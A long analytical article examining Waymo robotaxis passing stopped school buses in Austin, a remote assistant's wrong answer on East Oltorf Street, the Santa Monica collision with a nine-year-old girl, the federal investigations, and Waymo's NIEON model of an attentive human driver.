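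Waymo called the work a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" in a statement to FOX 7 Austin. The recall report describes a fault that occurs after the cars have yielded to a bus, and nothing in the description suggests that they had difficulty seeing its lights. If that were the whole problem, Waymo would have had little need to record the lights on seven different buses. The session suggests that Waymo's engineers also doubted whether the cars could reliably tell when a bus's signals were on. In February, Peña told a Senate hearing that Waymo was working with the district to collect data on lighting patterns, according to The Verge.

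Recordings like these could help with recognition, since lamps differ between makes of bus. They are less likely to help with the rest of the task, because a parking lot has no children stepping off a curb and no line of traffic behind the car. Four hours with two cars also covers few of the conditions in which buses run. Koopman took the need for extra training data as a sign that Waymo was struggling to get the behavior right. If Cummings is correct about end-to-end learning, adding examples may make a mistake rarer without ruling it out, because the model works by probabilities.

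"The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said. Those violations don't necessarily mean the session failed. Waymo was still reviewing the recordings in January, so the cars involved may not have had any software based on them.

Koopman thought that Waymo should not have been learning on public streets. He argued that it should have removed loading school buses from its operational design domain until it could show that the cars handled them properly. Cummings agreed that a pause was reasonable and called it a light burden, "45 minutes in the morning and 45 minutes in the afternoon." But Austin ISD had asked for a pause of more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, which gave Waymo a commercial reason to resist.

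Koopman also proposed narrower measures. Waymo could have kept its cars away from bus stops around the scheduled times, which school districts publish, or put safety drivers in the cars that operated near buses. It could also have programmed the cars to treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights showed. Some cars would then have waited needlessly behind an empty bus, but Waymo would have reduced the risk from a misread signal while its engineers worked out why the cars kept passing buses.

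## January 2026: violations after the recall and a remote assistant's error

Waymo filed its recall report on 10 December 2025. A Waymo car passed an Austin school bus the next day, and the district recorded further violations on 13 December, 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin. On 19 December, Blad reported, a car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus with its stop arm out. That sounds more like the Atlanta cars that crossed a double yellow line than a car clearing the way for a bus. The 12 January violation was different because a person had a part in it.

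### Six vehicles on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 that morning, an Austin ISD bus heading west stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and the two stop arms on the driver's side were extended. The street has two through lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic, with no physical divider, so drivers in both directions had to stop. The NTSB reported daylight, clear weather, a dry road and a 35 mph speed limit.

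A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way in the left eastbound through lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the right eastbound lane before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No." The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a passenger vehicle behind it did the same.

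Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash. Until the agent replied, the robotaxi had behaved better than the drivers around it. When it drove off, the driver behind it may have assumed that the bus had finished loading.

The other traffic may have contributed to the mistake. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters story in The Star, says the passing vehicles prompted the car's question. The NTSB gives only the order of events, but the link is plausible. Several drivers passing a bus usually suggests that it isn't loading, and the three westbound vehicles drove between the Waymo car and the bus, where they could have briefly hidden the stop arms.

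### What the agent saw and why the car obeyed

Waymo's recall addressed a fault in which the software wrongly determined that the car was blocking a bus. On East Oltorf Street, the car moved after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information, and the new priorities in the November update did not protect against that kind of error.

Nobody has said publicly what the agent was looking at, or whether they rewound the video before answering. The bus was facing the car, and its stop arms were on the side nearer the eastbound lanes, so the signals should have been in view. But a strobe is dark between flashes, and an agent who glanced at the scene as another vehicle drove by might have thought the bus was merely parked.

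It is also unclear how long the agent took to answer. In a letter of 17 February, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo said that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds," including the time the agent spends reviewing the scene. Waymo measures agents on correctness and handling time, which gives them a reason to be quick, but there is no evidence yet that haste caused this error.

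Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had written to seven companies about their remote staff. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, raised three questions about the incident: whether the agent had a US driver's license, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed unsafe guidance. The first two seem less likely to explain what happened. Waymo's agents without US licenses are overseas, and this agent was in Michigan. Waymo puts the median one-way delay for its US centers at about 150 milliseconds, far shorter than the time the bus stood there with its lights on. A median does not rule out a bad connection that morning, but the information would have had to be very old to show the bus without its signals.

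Waymo says its automated driving system (ADS) can reject an agent's suggestion and resolves most of its questions before an agent answers. It also says the system may ask for help "even if the ADS can confidently proceed," so the question on East Oltorf Street does not prove that the car couldn't read the signals.

The software may have failed to recognize, in good light, whether a bus had its red lights on. Waymo's session with seven buses in a parking lot the month before suggests that its engineers were worried about such a problem. Or the software may have detected the signals, which would explain why the car stopped first, and then given more weight to the agent's "No." In that case, the safeguard that Waymo describes did not work.

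The safeguard may be weaker for this kind of question. In Waymo's example of a car overruling its advisers, the car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride into it. The car can check a path against what its sensors detect, but it has much less to check an answer against when the answer concerns the thing it was unsure about.

The agent's wrong "No" sent the car past boarding students, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have delayed it briefly. Waymo could therefore reasonably have required a second agent to agree before the car moved, or made the car wait until its cameras showed the stop arms folded. Waymo told Markey that it immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes and retrains them before they return to live work. Retraining may improve that agent, but a different one may well handle the next such request.

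Some coverage treated the cause as settled. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) contradicts its own headline by reporting that the agency has yet to determine the probable cause. The Texas Tribune reported that the car passed the bus because an agent incorrectly told it that it could. But the agent had answered a question about the bus, and the software then decided to drive.

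The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Its preliminary account, released on 3 March, says that the information is subject to change and that all aspects of the incident remain under investigation. If the NTSB blames the agent, the obvious remedy is better training, but if it blames the software's reliance on a single answer, Waymo will have to change the design. It could well blame both, since, as Koopman notes, its reports typically identify several contributing causes.

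### Twenty-four violations, then a federal investigation

On 14 January Austin ISD put the number of violations since August at 24. That total is made up of the 19 in its November letter, the one on 1 December and the four that followed. One violation is dated 13 December, a Saturday, so either a bus was running that day or someone recorded the date wrongly.

Another incident took place on 14 January, the day the district released its count. The NTSB lists it among the district's reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses and says the bus was on a special-needs route, but does not say whether the car had requested remote assistance. The district's count of 24 almost certainly excludes this incident, since the district's statement described the violation two days earlier as the latest. In early March, Pickford told The Texas Tribune that the district had issued Waymo 25 tickets, which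 is consistent with the count if the additional ticket was for the 14 January incident.

Waymo told FOX 7 Austin in January that there had been "material improvement in our performance since our software update." Every car had the update by 17 November, and there were six known incidents in Austin between then and 14 January. Excluding about three weeks of holidays, that is roughly one per school week, compared with 1.5 before. The rate fell, but the numbers are so small that the drop could be due to chance.

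The next seven weeks look better for Waymo. If the 25th ticket was for 14 January, the district ticketed no later violation before Pickford gave his figure. At the earlier rate, a gap that long would be very unlikely by chance, although some cases may still have been under review. Any improvement may also have been only local, because NHTSA later said, according to Reuters, that most of the incidents it knew of came after November 2025.

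The NTSB opened its investigation, HWY26FH007, on 23 January. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), the agency said it would "examine the interaction between Waymo vehicles and school buses stopped for loading and unloading." Peña called the investigation an opportunity to give the NTSB "transparent insights into our safety-first approach."

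Mark MacCarthy, who studies technology regulation at the Brookings Institution, told Blad that the investigation would resemble one into a plane crash, with thorough detail on matters such as speed, visibility and the vehicle's capabilities. Waymo told Markey that it logs every interaction between an agent and a car, so investigators should also be able to find out what happened in Novi.

### The case for a pause and Waymo's reasons for refusing

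With its new count, the district again asked Waymo to "cease operations in the mornings and afternoons" on school days and said it was still exploring "any and all legal recourse," according to School Transportation News. Blad reported that Atlanta's schools had also asked the company not to offer rides during pickup and drop-off hours.

Austin's case was stronger than in November because every car had been running the update for two months, and at least one had passed a bus in a way the recall did not describe. "The Waymos were not learning, and that was concerning to us," Pickford told The Texas Tribune.

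Waymo defended carrying on by saying that nobody had been hit, that performance had improved, and that its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses and pedestrians generally. Peña told a Senate hearing in early February that the company was evaluating each incident and had already built some fixes into its software. The Verge pointed out that he did not commit to keeping the cars away from school buses in the meantime.

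The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety. Even if one illegal pass in 50 ended with a car hitting a child, an unacceptable rate, 25 passes would most likely produce no collisions.

A researcher named Riggs, who had looked into the Austin cases, made a better argument for Waymo. He said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them and that people were reporting different situations as if they were the same. The East Oltorf Street case supports him to some extent, because the car stopped first and then got bad advice from a remote assistant, which is different from never slowing down.

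Riggs also said that the fleet learns as it grows, so once Waymo issues a patch "it shouldn't repeat the same error twice." The fleet may not have repeated an error, but if each violation had its own cause, fixing one does little to help predict when the next will happen. That is a reason to keep the cars away from school buses until the causes are better understood.

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Waymo's figure of 12 times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human benchmarks covers all its driving. Koopman wants a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human "in that same situation," so a good record elsewhere cannot offset a bad one around school buses. One of his readers objected that cars that do worse in a few rare situations might be worth accepting if they save many lives overall.

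That objection has some force against the full pause. Some of Waymo's riders would have gone with human drivers instead, and if Waymo's cars are as safe as it says, a few of those trips would have been more dangerous. Koopman puts the Austin fleet at about 200 cars. If they drive as much as Waymo's average car, and equally at all hours, a pause during the hours the district wanted would remove about 65,000 miles a week, or 650,000 over ten weeks. That is about half of one percent of the 127 million miles on which Waymo bases its safety claims. Heavier use at rush hour would raise the figure somewhat. But even a tenfold safety advantage would prevent few serious crashes over that distance.

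Pausing during the district's hours would have had a larger commercial cost because they covered both rush hours, but it would have prevented nearly all violations on regular school runs without Waymo having to diagnose their causes first. A pause limited to school days would not have covered 13 December, if that date is right.

The 90 minutes a day that Cummings had in mind might be enough for the streets outside a school, but bus stops are spread across the city. The district wanted Waymo's cars off the road from 5:20 a.m. because its buses start running long before school begins.

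Cummings also told The Verge that Waymo had brought the "big investigation" on itself, because it could have voluntarily stayed out of school zones until it had a fix. She may be right about the NTSB, which got involved only after the violations had continued for months, but NHTSA had opened its investigation in October, before Austin asked for anything.

The district's position was weak on what should end the pause. In November it had wanted a guarantee that the cars would obey the law, and Koopman wanted Waymo to prove the problem "completely solved," but no driver, human or automated, can meet that standard. An agreed number of encounters with loading buses without a violation would have been a more workable test, though the district would have needed Waymo's data to check it. Koopman has since asked what criteria should make a company stand down and whether outsiders should have a say.

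### Cheaper ways to keep the cars away from buses

Koopman's narrower proposals would have left most of the service running. Waymo could have kept its cars off bus routes, or at least away from scheduled stops around the times buses were due. This would have caused detours and longer waits, and quite a lot of them if main roads like East Oltorf Street were closed to the cars every morning. Cars relying on a timetable could also still have met buses that were running late. Stops on special-needs routes would have been harder to avoid, since those buses often collect students at home and the stops may not be on a published list.

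Live tracking would deal with late buses. Koopman notes that Austin ISD has had a bus-tracking app since 2016, so the data apparently existed. The district would have had to share it in a form the cars could use, while taking care over who could see where children were waiting, and other districts' buses would need their own feeds. The software could also have checked a remote agent's answer against the tracking data, because a bus standing at its scheduled stop at 7:55 on a Monday morning is very probably loading, regardless of what an agent in Michigan says.

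Safety drivers would cover more kinds of failure, because an attentive person in the car can brake for a bus the software misses. Waymo already employs professional drivers to validate its technology. But putting one in every car for eight hours a day would mean hiring for about 200 cars in Austin alone, and during those hours the cars would lose their main difference from taxis. The drivers would also have to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong.

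The simplest proposal was to treat stopped school buses as outside the operational design domain. Koopman wanted the cars to avoid them where possible and shut down safely on meeting one. In practice, a car could stop until the bus left. The law already requires cars to wait while a bus is loading, so the proposal would add delay only when a bus was parked or broken down. A robotaxi might then block a lane until someone came to deal with it, which would be a real nuisance on a busy street.

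Koopman's rule would not have helped with cars that never recognized the bus, and Austin's cameras had recorded some that did not appear to slow. Those cases required better detection, a safety driver or a pause in operations. But on 12 January the car had already stopped, before any other vehicle on the street. Under the rule, it would have waited for the bus to leave without needing to query a remote assistant about the signals.

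## 23 January 2026: the collision near a Santa Monica school

Eleven days after the violation on East Oltorf Street, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near Grant Elementary School in Santa Monica. No account of the collision mentions a school bus, so the fault behind Waymo's December recall probably played no part. This time, federal investigators wanted to know how carefully the cars drive near a school while children are arriving.

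### The collision on 24th Street

The NTSB reconstructed the sequence with video from a school surveillance camera and from the car. Shortly before 8:30 a.m., the car dropped off a passenger on Pearl Street, at the stop sign in front of the school. It then turned left and headed north on 24th Street with nobody inside. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

Five vehicles were lined up in the southbound lane of 24th Street at the Pearl Street stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car's lane. She moved to the front of that vehicle and quickly crossed the street between it and the fourth, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was driving past the line from front to back, so it reached the Suburban before the gap, and the large SUV probably hid the girl until she stepped out.

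The Waymo car was traveling at 17 mph and braked, but hit the child near its right front headlight. She had come from the car's left, so she was already most of the way across its path. If she had set off a moment earlier, the car would probably have missed her, and a moment later it would have hit her more squarely.

She fell, then walked to the east curb. The car kept braking and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, where the agent in the 12 January violation also worked, called 911. The agent later directed the car to the curb farther north, where it stayed until the Santa Monica police arrived.

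The NTSB has not said when the car first detected the girl or how fast it was going when it hit her. Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists a speed of 6 mph. Both figures come from Waymo, but investigators can check them against the car's data. The girl walked away, which is consistent with a low speed.

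### A 15 mph zone that ended 40 feet earlier

Waymo published the 17 mph figure before the exact point of impact was public, and commentators disagreed about whether the car had been speeding. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* reported from a visit to the school that the limit was 15 mph "when children are present," and concluded that the car had been speeding. The Autopian, a car website, called 17 mph "well below" California's 25 mph limit for school areas.

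According to the NTSB, the car hit the girl on 24th Street in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet north of where the street's 15 mph school zone ends. The car was traveling 8 mph under the limit when it hit her.

The default limit near a California school is 25 mph while children are coming or going, as the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 382* (2025) sets out. A city can declare a 15 mph limit on some residential streets under the California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 22358.4*, but it takes effect only once the city has put up signs, which can stand up to 500 feet from the school grounds. Santa Monica may therefore have been able to extend the 15 mph zone past the place where the car hit the girl, if that part of the street met the other conditions.

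Nobody has made public the car's speed inside the 15 mph zone. Damien Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, wrote that the car was likely over the limit moments before the collision. He was wrong that California school zones automatically have a 15 mph limit, but his suspicion is reasonable, since a car going 17 mph covers 40 feet in about 1.6 seconds.

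It is also possible that the car obeyed both limits. It had recently turned a corner and may still have been gaining speed, and even gentle acceleration would take a car from 15 to 17 mph in less than 40 feet. If it did break the lower limit, it probably did so by very little. But a small excess would matter more than it would for one human driver, because it could come from a mapping error or a deliberate tolerance in the software that might also make other Waymo cars speed near other schools.

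### Differences between the accounts

Police and federal agencies disagree about whether the collision injured the girl. Lieutenant Lewis Gilmour, a police spokesman, called it a "low speed, non-injury collision" in FOX 2 Detroit's *Waymo vehicle hits child in Santa Monica*, which described the student as unharmed. WHMI published a longer version of the police statement, which said that fire department personnel had evaluated her at the scene with a parent present. The NTSB wrote that she reported minor injuries and did not need medical transport. Waymo had also told NHTSA that her injuries were minor.

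These accounts may describe different moments. A frightened child may not mention a scrape or bruise until later. Waymo also had little reason to exaggerate the girl's injuries, since it had to report the collision whether or not she was hurt, and an uninjured child would have been better publicity. The federal version is probably right.

Early reports from FOX 2 Detroit and Santa Monica Daily Press (*Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle Near Santa Monica*) also gave the wrong time for the collision, about 7:40 a.m. Waymo's crash report gives 8:28, and according to the police statement in WHMI, officers responded at about 8:31, which fits the NTSB's account.

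More importantly, the accounts differ on the vehicle that hid the girl. In NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's investigation, she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with several other double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo's blog post mentions only a "tall SUV" that had stopped, and its crash report describes vehicles "stopped in the opposing lane." The NTSB found that the SUV was waiting in line at a stop sign.

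The NTSB is more likely to be right about the Suburban, because its later account draws on video, while NHTSA wrote its notice within five days of the collision. There may well have been double-parked cars elsewhere near the school. The NTSB's version makes the scene more ordinary, since a line of cars at a stop sign beside a school probably forms on most mornings, while a double-parked SUV suggests that another driver broke the rules and created an unusual hazard. Parents in such a line may let their children out before they reach the front, and a driver who knows schools would expect this.

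Newton's article, published by the local news site Santa Monica Next, also gave Waymo more credit than the NTSB had. He wrote that the agency had concluded the car "did not behave recklessly," had found no evidence that it was speeding, and had found that its system detected the child and braked heavily, greatly reducing its speed. The NTSB's preliminary account contains none of these conclusions. It gives the car's speed and the nearby speed limits and states that the car braked, but it does not assess whether the car was driving carefully or lawfully.

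The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause and says all aspects of the crash remain under investigation. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* stayed much closer to what the agency had published.

### From the call to NHTSA to the public announcement

Waymo contacted NHTSA on the day of the collision. It described this as voluntary, which is fair, since the Standing General Order gave it five days to report. It filed the formal report on 28 January, the fifth day, and NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26001 that day.

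Waymo published its blog post late that evening, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). NHTSA published its notice on 29 January, and the NTSB said it would also investigate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child near school* (2026). The NTSB's investigation number is HWY26FH008.

Waymo mentioned in its blog post that NHTSA intended to investigate, so it knew the collision was likely to become public. By posting first, it got its own account into the early coverage, including an estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Eleanor Hawkins, commenting in Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, called transparency in such moments "foundational to protecting Waymo's reputation."

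Waymo told the regulator promptly and the public later, which is not unusual for a company facing an investigation. The omissions from its post are harder to defend. Waymo wrote that its car had "made contact with a young pedestrian" in Santa Monica, but did not mention the school, the morning drop-off, the 15 mph zone or the passenger the car had just let out in front of the school. Someone who read only the post would have thought that a child had run into an ordinary street, and had no reason to ask whether the car should have been going more slowly.

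Other official responses were limited at first. A California DMV spokesperson told KQED that the department and the California Highway Patrol had met with Waymo and reviewed the incident, and that the DMV was working with both federal agencies. The school district said the student was safe and, according to Ramesh, repeated its traffic safety messages at its schools. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reported that the Teamsters union wanted California to suspend Waymo's permit.

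### What NHTSA is examining

PE26001 began with one collision and one injury but covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, the same number as the December recall. NHTSA is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school and what Waymo did after the impact. It is also examining how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it follows posted speed limits.

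After the notice, NHTSA sent Waymo a detailed request for information. Matthew Schwall, Waymo's senior director of safety, signed the company's reply. The public copy includes NHTSA's questions, but Waymo's answers are blank.

Whether the car was cautious enough depends on more than whether it kept to the speed limit. Police emphasized that the student had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. That is relevant to who caused the collision, but children near a school often cross in the wrong place, and a careful driver allows for it. College Towns argued that cars should pass the school at "a snail's pace" during drop-off, even if the speed limit is higher.

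The car also had some warning, because it had just stopped in front of the school while, according to NHTSA, other children and a crossing guard were in the area. Waymo reported that the car was within its operational design domain, so the company considered the system able to handle these streets during drop-off. Waymo could have programmed its cars to leave the area more slowly or to let passengers out a few blocks away.

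NHTSA asked how the cars detect and classify children, individually and in groups. A car that detects each child in view may still not account for others it can't see. The agency also asked how many times each car had driven through a school zone and how many times it had picked up or dropped off a passenger in one. Those figures would show whether the Santa Monica trip was unusual.

The agency asked how Waymo identifies and maps school zones, how it determines the speed limit in each, and whether its approach varies by location. This is harder than reading an ordinary speed limit sign, because a limit that applies "when children are present" requires the car either to judge whether they are or to assume so at certain times, and on 24th Street the limit changes partway along a block. Riggs, the researcher who had looked into the Austin cases, told KQED that Waymo's cars obey the limit in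 school zones, unlike many human drivers.

NHTSA should be able to determine whether this car did. It requested video of the 30 seconds before contact and a reconstruction that includes the car's speed, like those it had requested for the school bus incidents. Those 30 seconds should cover the turn onto 24th Street and the whole drive through the 15 mph zone there. The reconstruction may also show whether, before the girl appeared, the car's software had accounted for the possibility that someone might step out from the line of vehicles. NHTSA also requested any tests or simulations related to the incident, which should include Waymo's modeling of how a human driver would have performed.

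Waymo's conduct after the impact looks reasonable in the NTSB's account. The car stopped quickly, an agent called 911, and the car moved again only later, at the agent's direction. But stopping is not always enough. In November 2025, according to KQED, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out, and stayed there until emergency crews lifted it. Waymo said the passenger had tried to get out before the car had fully stopped. A car in that position has to detect where the person is before anyone can decide whether it should move.

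The girl had walked to the curb on the side of the street where the car later pulled over. NHTSA asked whether the car itself had detected a collision, when it requested remote assistance, and how much delay there was on the connection. Investigators could use the answers to work out what the agent in Novi knew about the girl when sending the car toward the curb.

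## Would an attentive human driver have hit the child harder?

Waymo's main defense was that a human driver would have hit the girl harder. In a 28 January post, Waymo wrote that the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that "a fully attentive human driver in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. It attributed the 14 mph estimate to "our peer-reviewed model" but did not show the calculation.

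### The driver in the model

The post does not name the model, but it was almost certainly NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict." *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the figure came from the model Waymo had used for several years before introducing a new one in June.

NIEON simulates a driver who is sober, awake and looking toward the danger when it appears. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that nobody drives like this all the time, because every driver sometimes looks away to adjust the controls or reach for something. NIEON therefore sets a higher standard for emergency reactions than the average driver would.

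Traditional models give drivers a fixed response time, such as 1.25 seconds for an unexpected event. Waymo's researchers rejected that approach because people respond faster when a danger develops abruptly. In their method, a reviewer studies a recording and marks when something first contradicts what a driver would expect, such as the car ahead braking for no visible reason. The reviewer also marks when the danger has become unmistakable. The gap between the two moments is the ramp-up time, and the longer it is, the later the simulated driver responds. For rear-end conflicts, the researchers arrived at this formula, in seconds:

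response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

A driver facing an instantly obvious danger starts braking after 0.63 seconds, including the time to move a foot to the pedal. If the danger takes two seconds to become clear, the response takes about 1.6 seconds. A child coming out from behind an SUV is probably close to the first case, since she may already be entering the lane when she becomes visible.

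Waymo uses other versions of the formula for other kinds of conflict. According to Kusano and colleagues, Waymo assumes in its safety testing that humans respond faster in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in those with vehicles. Waymo has not said what response time it used for the Santa Monica collision.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues set the simulated driver's deceleration to increase by 30 m/s² every second after the driver responds, until it reaches 8.3 m/s². This is hard braking, about 85 percent of the acceleration due to gravity, and the driver reaches it in just over a quarter of a second. The researchers based both values on what human drivers did in crashes and near-crashes.

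The NIEON model also simulates swerving left and right while braking, and Waymo normally counts whichever option turns out best. A real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome. If Waymo followed its usual method, it gave the simulated driver some advantages that few people would have had on 24th Street.

### How well researchers have tested it

Waymo's researchers fitted the rear-end formula to 36 crashes and near-crashes from a study that had recorded more than 3,000 Americans' everyday driving. They then used it to predict average response times in four driving simulator experiments not used in the fitting. The formula explained 62 percent of the variation between those averages. That is decent for such a simple formula, but four averages are a small test, and every conflict involved a vehicle ahead, not a pedestrian. Scanlon and colleagues write that Waymo used additional driving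 data for a wide range of other scenarios, though they do not present their paper as a full technical account of the model.

A Waymo study compared the company's system with NIEON, its model of an attentive human driver, in simulations of 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's system avoided 12 of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, compared with 10 collisions and 84 percent for NIEON. NIEON is clearly not a weak benchmark, but the study did not test whether real attentive drivers would have responded as the model did. All four authors worked for Waymo, although an outside engineering firm reconstructed the original crashes without knowing who would use the reconstructions.

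Waymo's description of the model as peer-reviewed is fair. Trent Victor, one of the four authors, said that reviewers had assessed both the response-time study and the Chandler study before Waymo submitted them to a journal, according to *Waymo av safety study response time crash avoidance*. SAE International published the Chandler study, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), on 7 April, ten weeks after Waymo's post about the girl. But a review of the general method does not check a particular use of it, and a sound model can give a wrong answer if someone enters the wrong distance or moment.

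Evidence on this type of model is mixed. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that model road users as acting once enough evidence has built up. In several comparisons, such models described the timing of people's responses better than fixed delays did, but most of the publications did not test their models on new data. The review is not entirely independent of Waymo, because co-author Arkady Zgonnikov of Delft University of Technology also worked with the company on its newer model.

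### A quarter of a second

Waymo does not appear to have published its calculation for the collision. To check it, an outsider would need to know how far the car was from the girl when she came into view, when the simulated driver responded, and whether that driver could swerve. The post gives only three rounded speeds, but with the published braking values, they are enough for a rough estimate of how much the timing mattered. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has made the estimate below.

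A driver who brakes the way NIEON does needs about 0.3 seconds and 7 feet to slow from 17 to 14 mph, and about 0.7 seconds and 13 feet to slow from 17 to 6 mph. If the Waymo car braked equally hard, it must have started braking about 6 feet earlier than the simulated human, a distance a car covers in a quarter of a second at 17 mph.

Waymo's claim about reaction speed is plausible, even without the calculations behind it. A computer watching in all directions could well react a quarter of a second sooner than a person, especially if the person has to move a foot to the brake.

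But the 14 mph figure is very sensitive to timing. NIEON uses a single response time for each situation, while the response times of real attentive drivers vary. A driver who responded 0.3 seconds later than the simulated one would have hit the girl at the full 17 mph, and one who responded a quarter of a second sooner would have hit her at about the same speed as the Waymo car did.

The method relies on timing judgments that can differ by about that much. When two reviewers marked the videos for the rear-end formula, they discussed a disagreement only if it was at least 0.3 seconds. Waymo's sensors should allow more precise timing than those videos, but a range of likely impact speeds would still have been more informative than one number.

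### The same braking from 15 mph

A small difference in approach speed would have affected the impact speed as much as a faster reaction. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls in proportion to its braking distance. The Waymo car slowed from 17 to 6 mph, a drop of 17² − 6² = 253 in squared miles per hour, and the simulated human slowed from 17 to 14 mph, a drop of 17² − 14² = 93.

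Suppose that each had approached at a different speed but started braking at the same point and equally hard. They would then have shed the same amounts. From 15 mph, whose square is 225, the Waymo car would have stopped short of the girl. The simulated human would have hit her at the square root of 225 − 93, or about 11.5 mph. The same simple calculation, which is not Waymo's or the investigators', gives these results for other speeds:

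| Approach speed | Impact speed with the Waymo car's braking | Impact speed with the simulated human's braking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | Stops in time | 3 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | 7 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11.5 mph |
| 16 mph | 2 mph | 13 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph | 17.5 mph |
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 23 mph |

Rounding does not change the main result. Even if the car was actually going 16.5 mph, it braked hard enough that it would have stopped in time from 15 mph, though perhaps with only a foot or so to spare. A human driver's impact speed from 15 mph is less certain and could be anywhere from 10 to 13 mph, depending on how Waymo rounded its numbers.

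Assuming that braking starts at the same point at any speed understates the benefit of driving slower. A slower car covers less road while the driver reacts, which leaves more room to brake. With a response time of 0.63 seconds, the simulated human driver would have hit the girl at about 9 mph when approaching at 15 mph, and would have stopped just in time when approaching at 13 mph. At 25 mph, the driver would have hit her before starting to brake.

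The girl was moving too, "at a rapid pace" according to the NTSB, and she had almost cleared the car's path. A slower car would have arrived later and might have missed her without braking. The Waymo car hit her about 40 feet beyond the 15 mph zone and, on the estimate above, braked over roughly the last 13 feet. If it had driven from the end of the zone to where it began braking at 15 mph instead of 17, it would have been at most about 3 feet farther back when she appeared. Its speed inside the zone is still not public.

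### What the difference means for injury

A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car has more than five times as much at 14 mph as at 6 mph. Waymo was therefore right to treat the difference as important, although five times the energy does not make an injury five times as likely.

In its simulations, Waymo uses curves that convert a pedestrian's impact speed into a probability of serious injury. It has not published that probability for the Santa Monica collision, at either 6 or 14 mph.

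The curves are also less suited to a nine-year-old than to an adult because they do not account for age. Kusano and colleagues compensated by setting a stricter threshold for children, who are more likely to contact the lower part of a vehicle. A simulated collision counts as a serious injury event if the estimated probability reaches 10 percent for an adult pedestrian, but only 1.5 percent for a child. The stricter threshold is a precaution and does not mean that researchers have found children to be nearly seven times as vulnerable.

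Commentators on both sides claimed more than this evidence supports. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Responds Regarding Child Hit By Robotaxi* suggested that the girl could have been killed and that the outcome could have been worse with a human driver. Koopman wrote that Waymo had come "so very close to a fatal crash." Most pedestrians hit at 14 mph survive, and a death at under 6 mph would be unusual. Still, a child who falls can end up under a wheel even at low speed, and a curve based on impact speed captures little of that danger.

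### Whether the car should already have been going slower

The simulated human in Waymo's comparison was going 17 mph because the Waymo car was going that speed. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish collision avoidance, meaning emergency braking or swerving, from conflict avoidance, meaning what a driver does beforehand to stay out of danger. NIEON models only collision avoidance. It starts with the robotaxi's speed and position at the beginning of the conflict, which already reflect how cautiously the robotaxi had been driving.

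This kind of comparison can show that the car reacted quickly, but not that it was driving carefully. If the car had passed the line of vehicles at 25 mph, the simulated human would have too, and by the rough calculation above, Waymo could still have reported a lower impact speed for its car than for the human.

Koopman's main argument in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* is that the robotaxi should be compared with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks before anyone steps out. He writes that a child emerging between vehicles during drop-off is "not an exotic, unexpected event." He also doubts that the word "suddenly" in Waymo's account explains much, since a pedestrian coming out from behind an SUV almost always appears suddenly.

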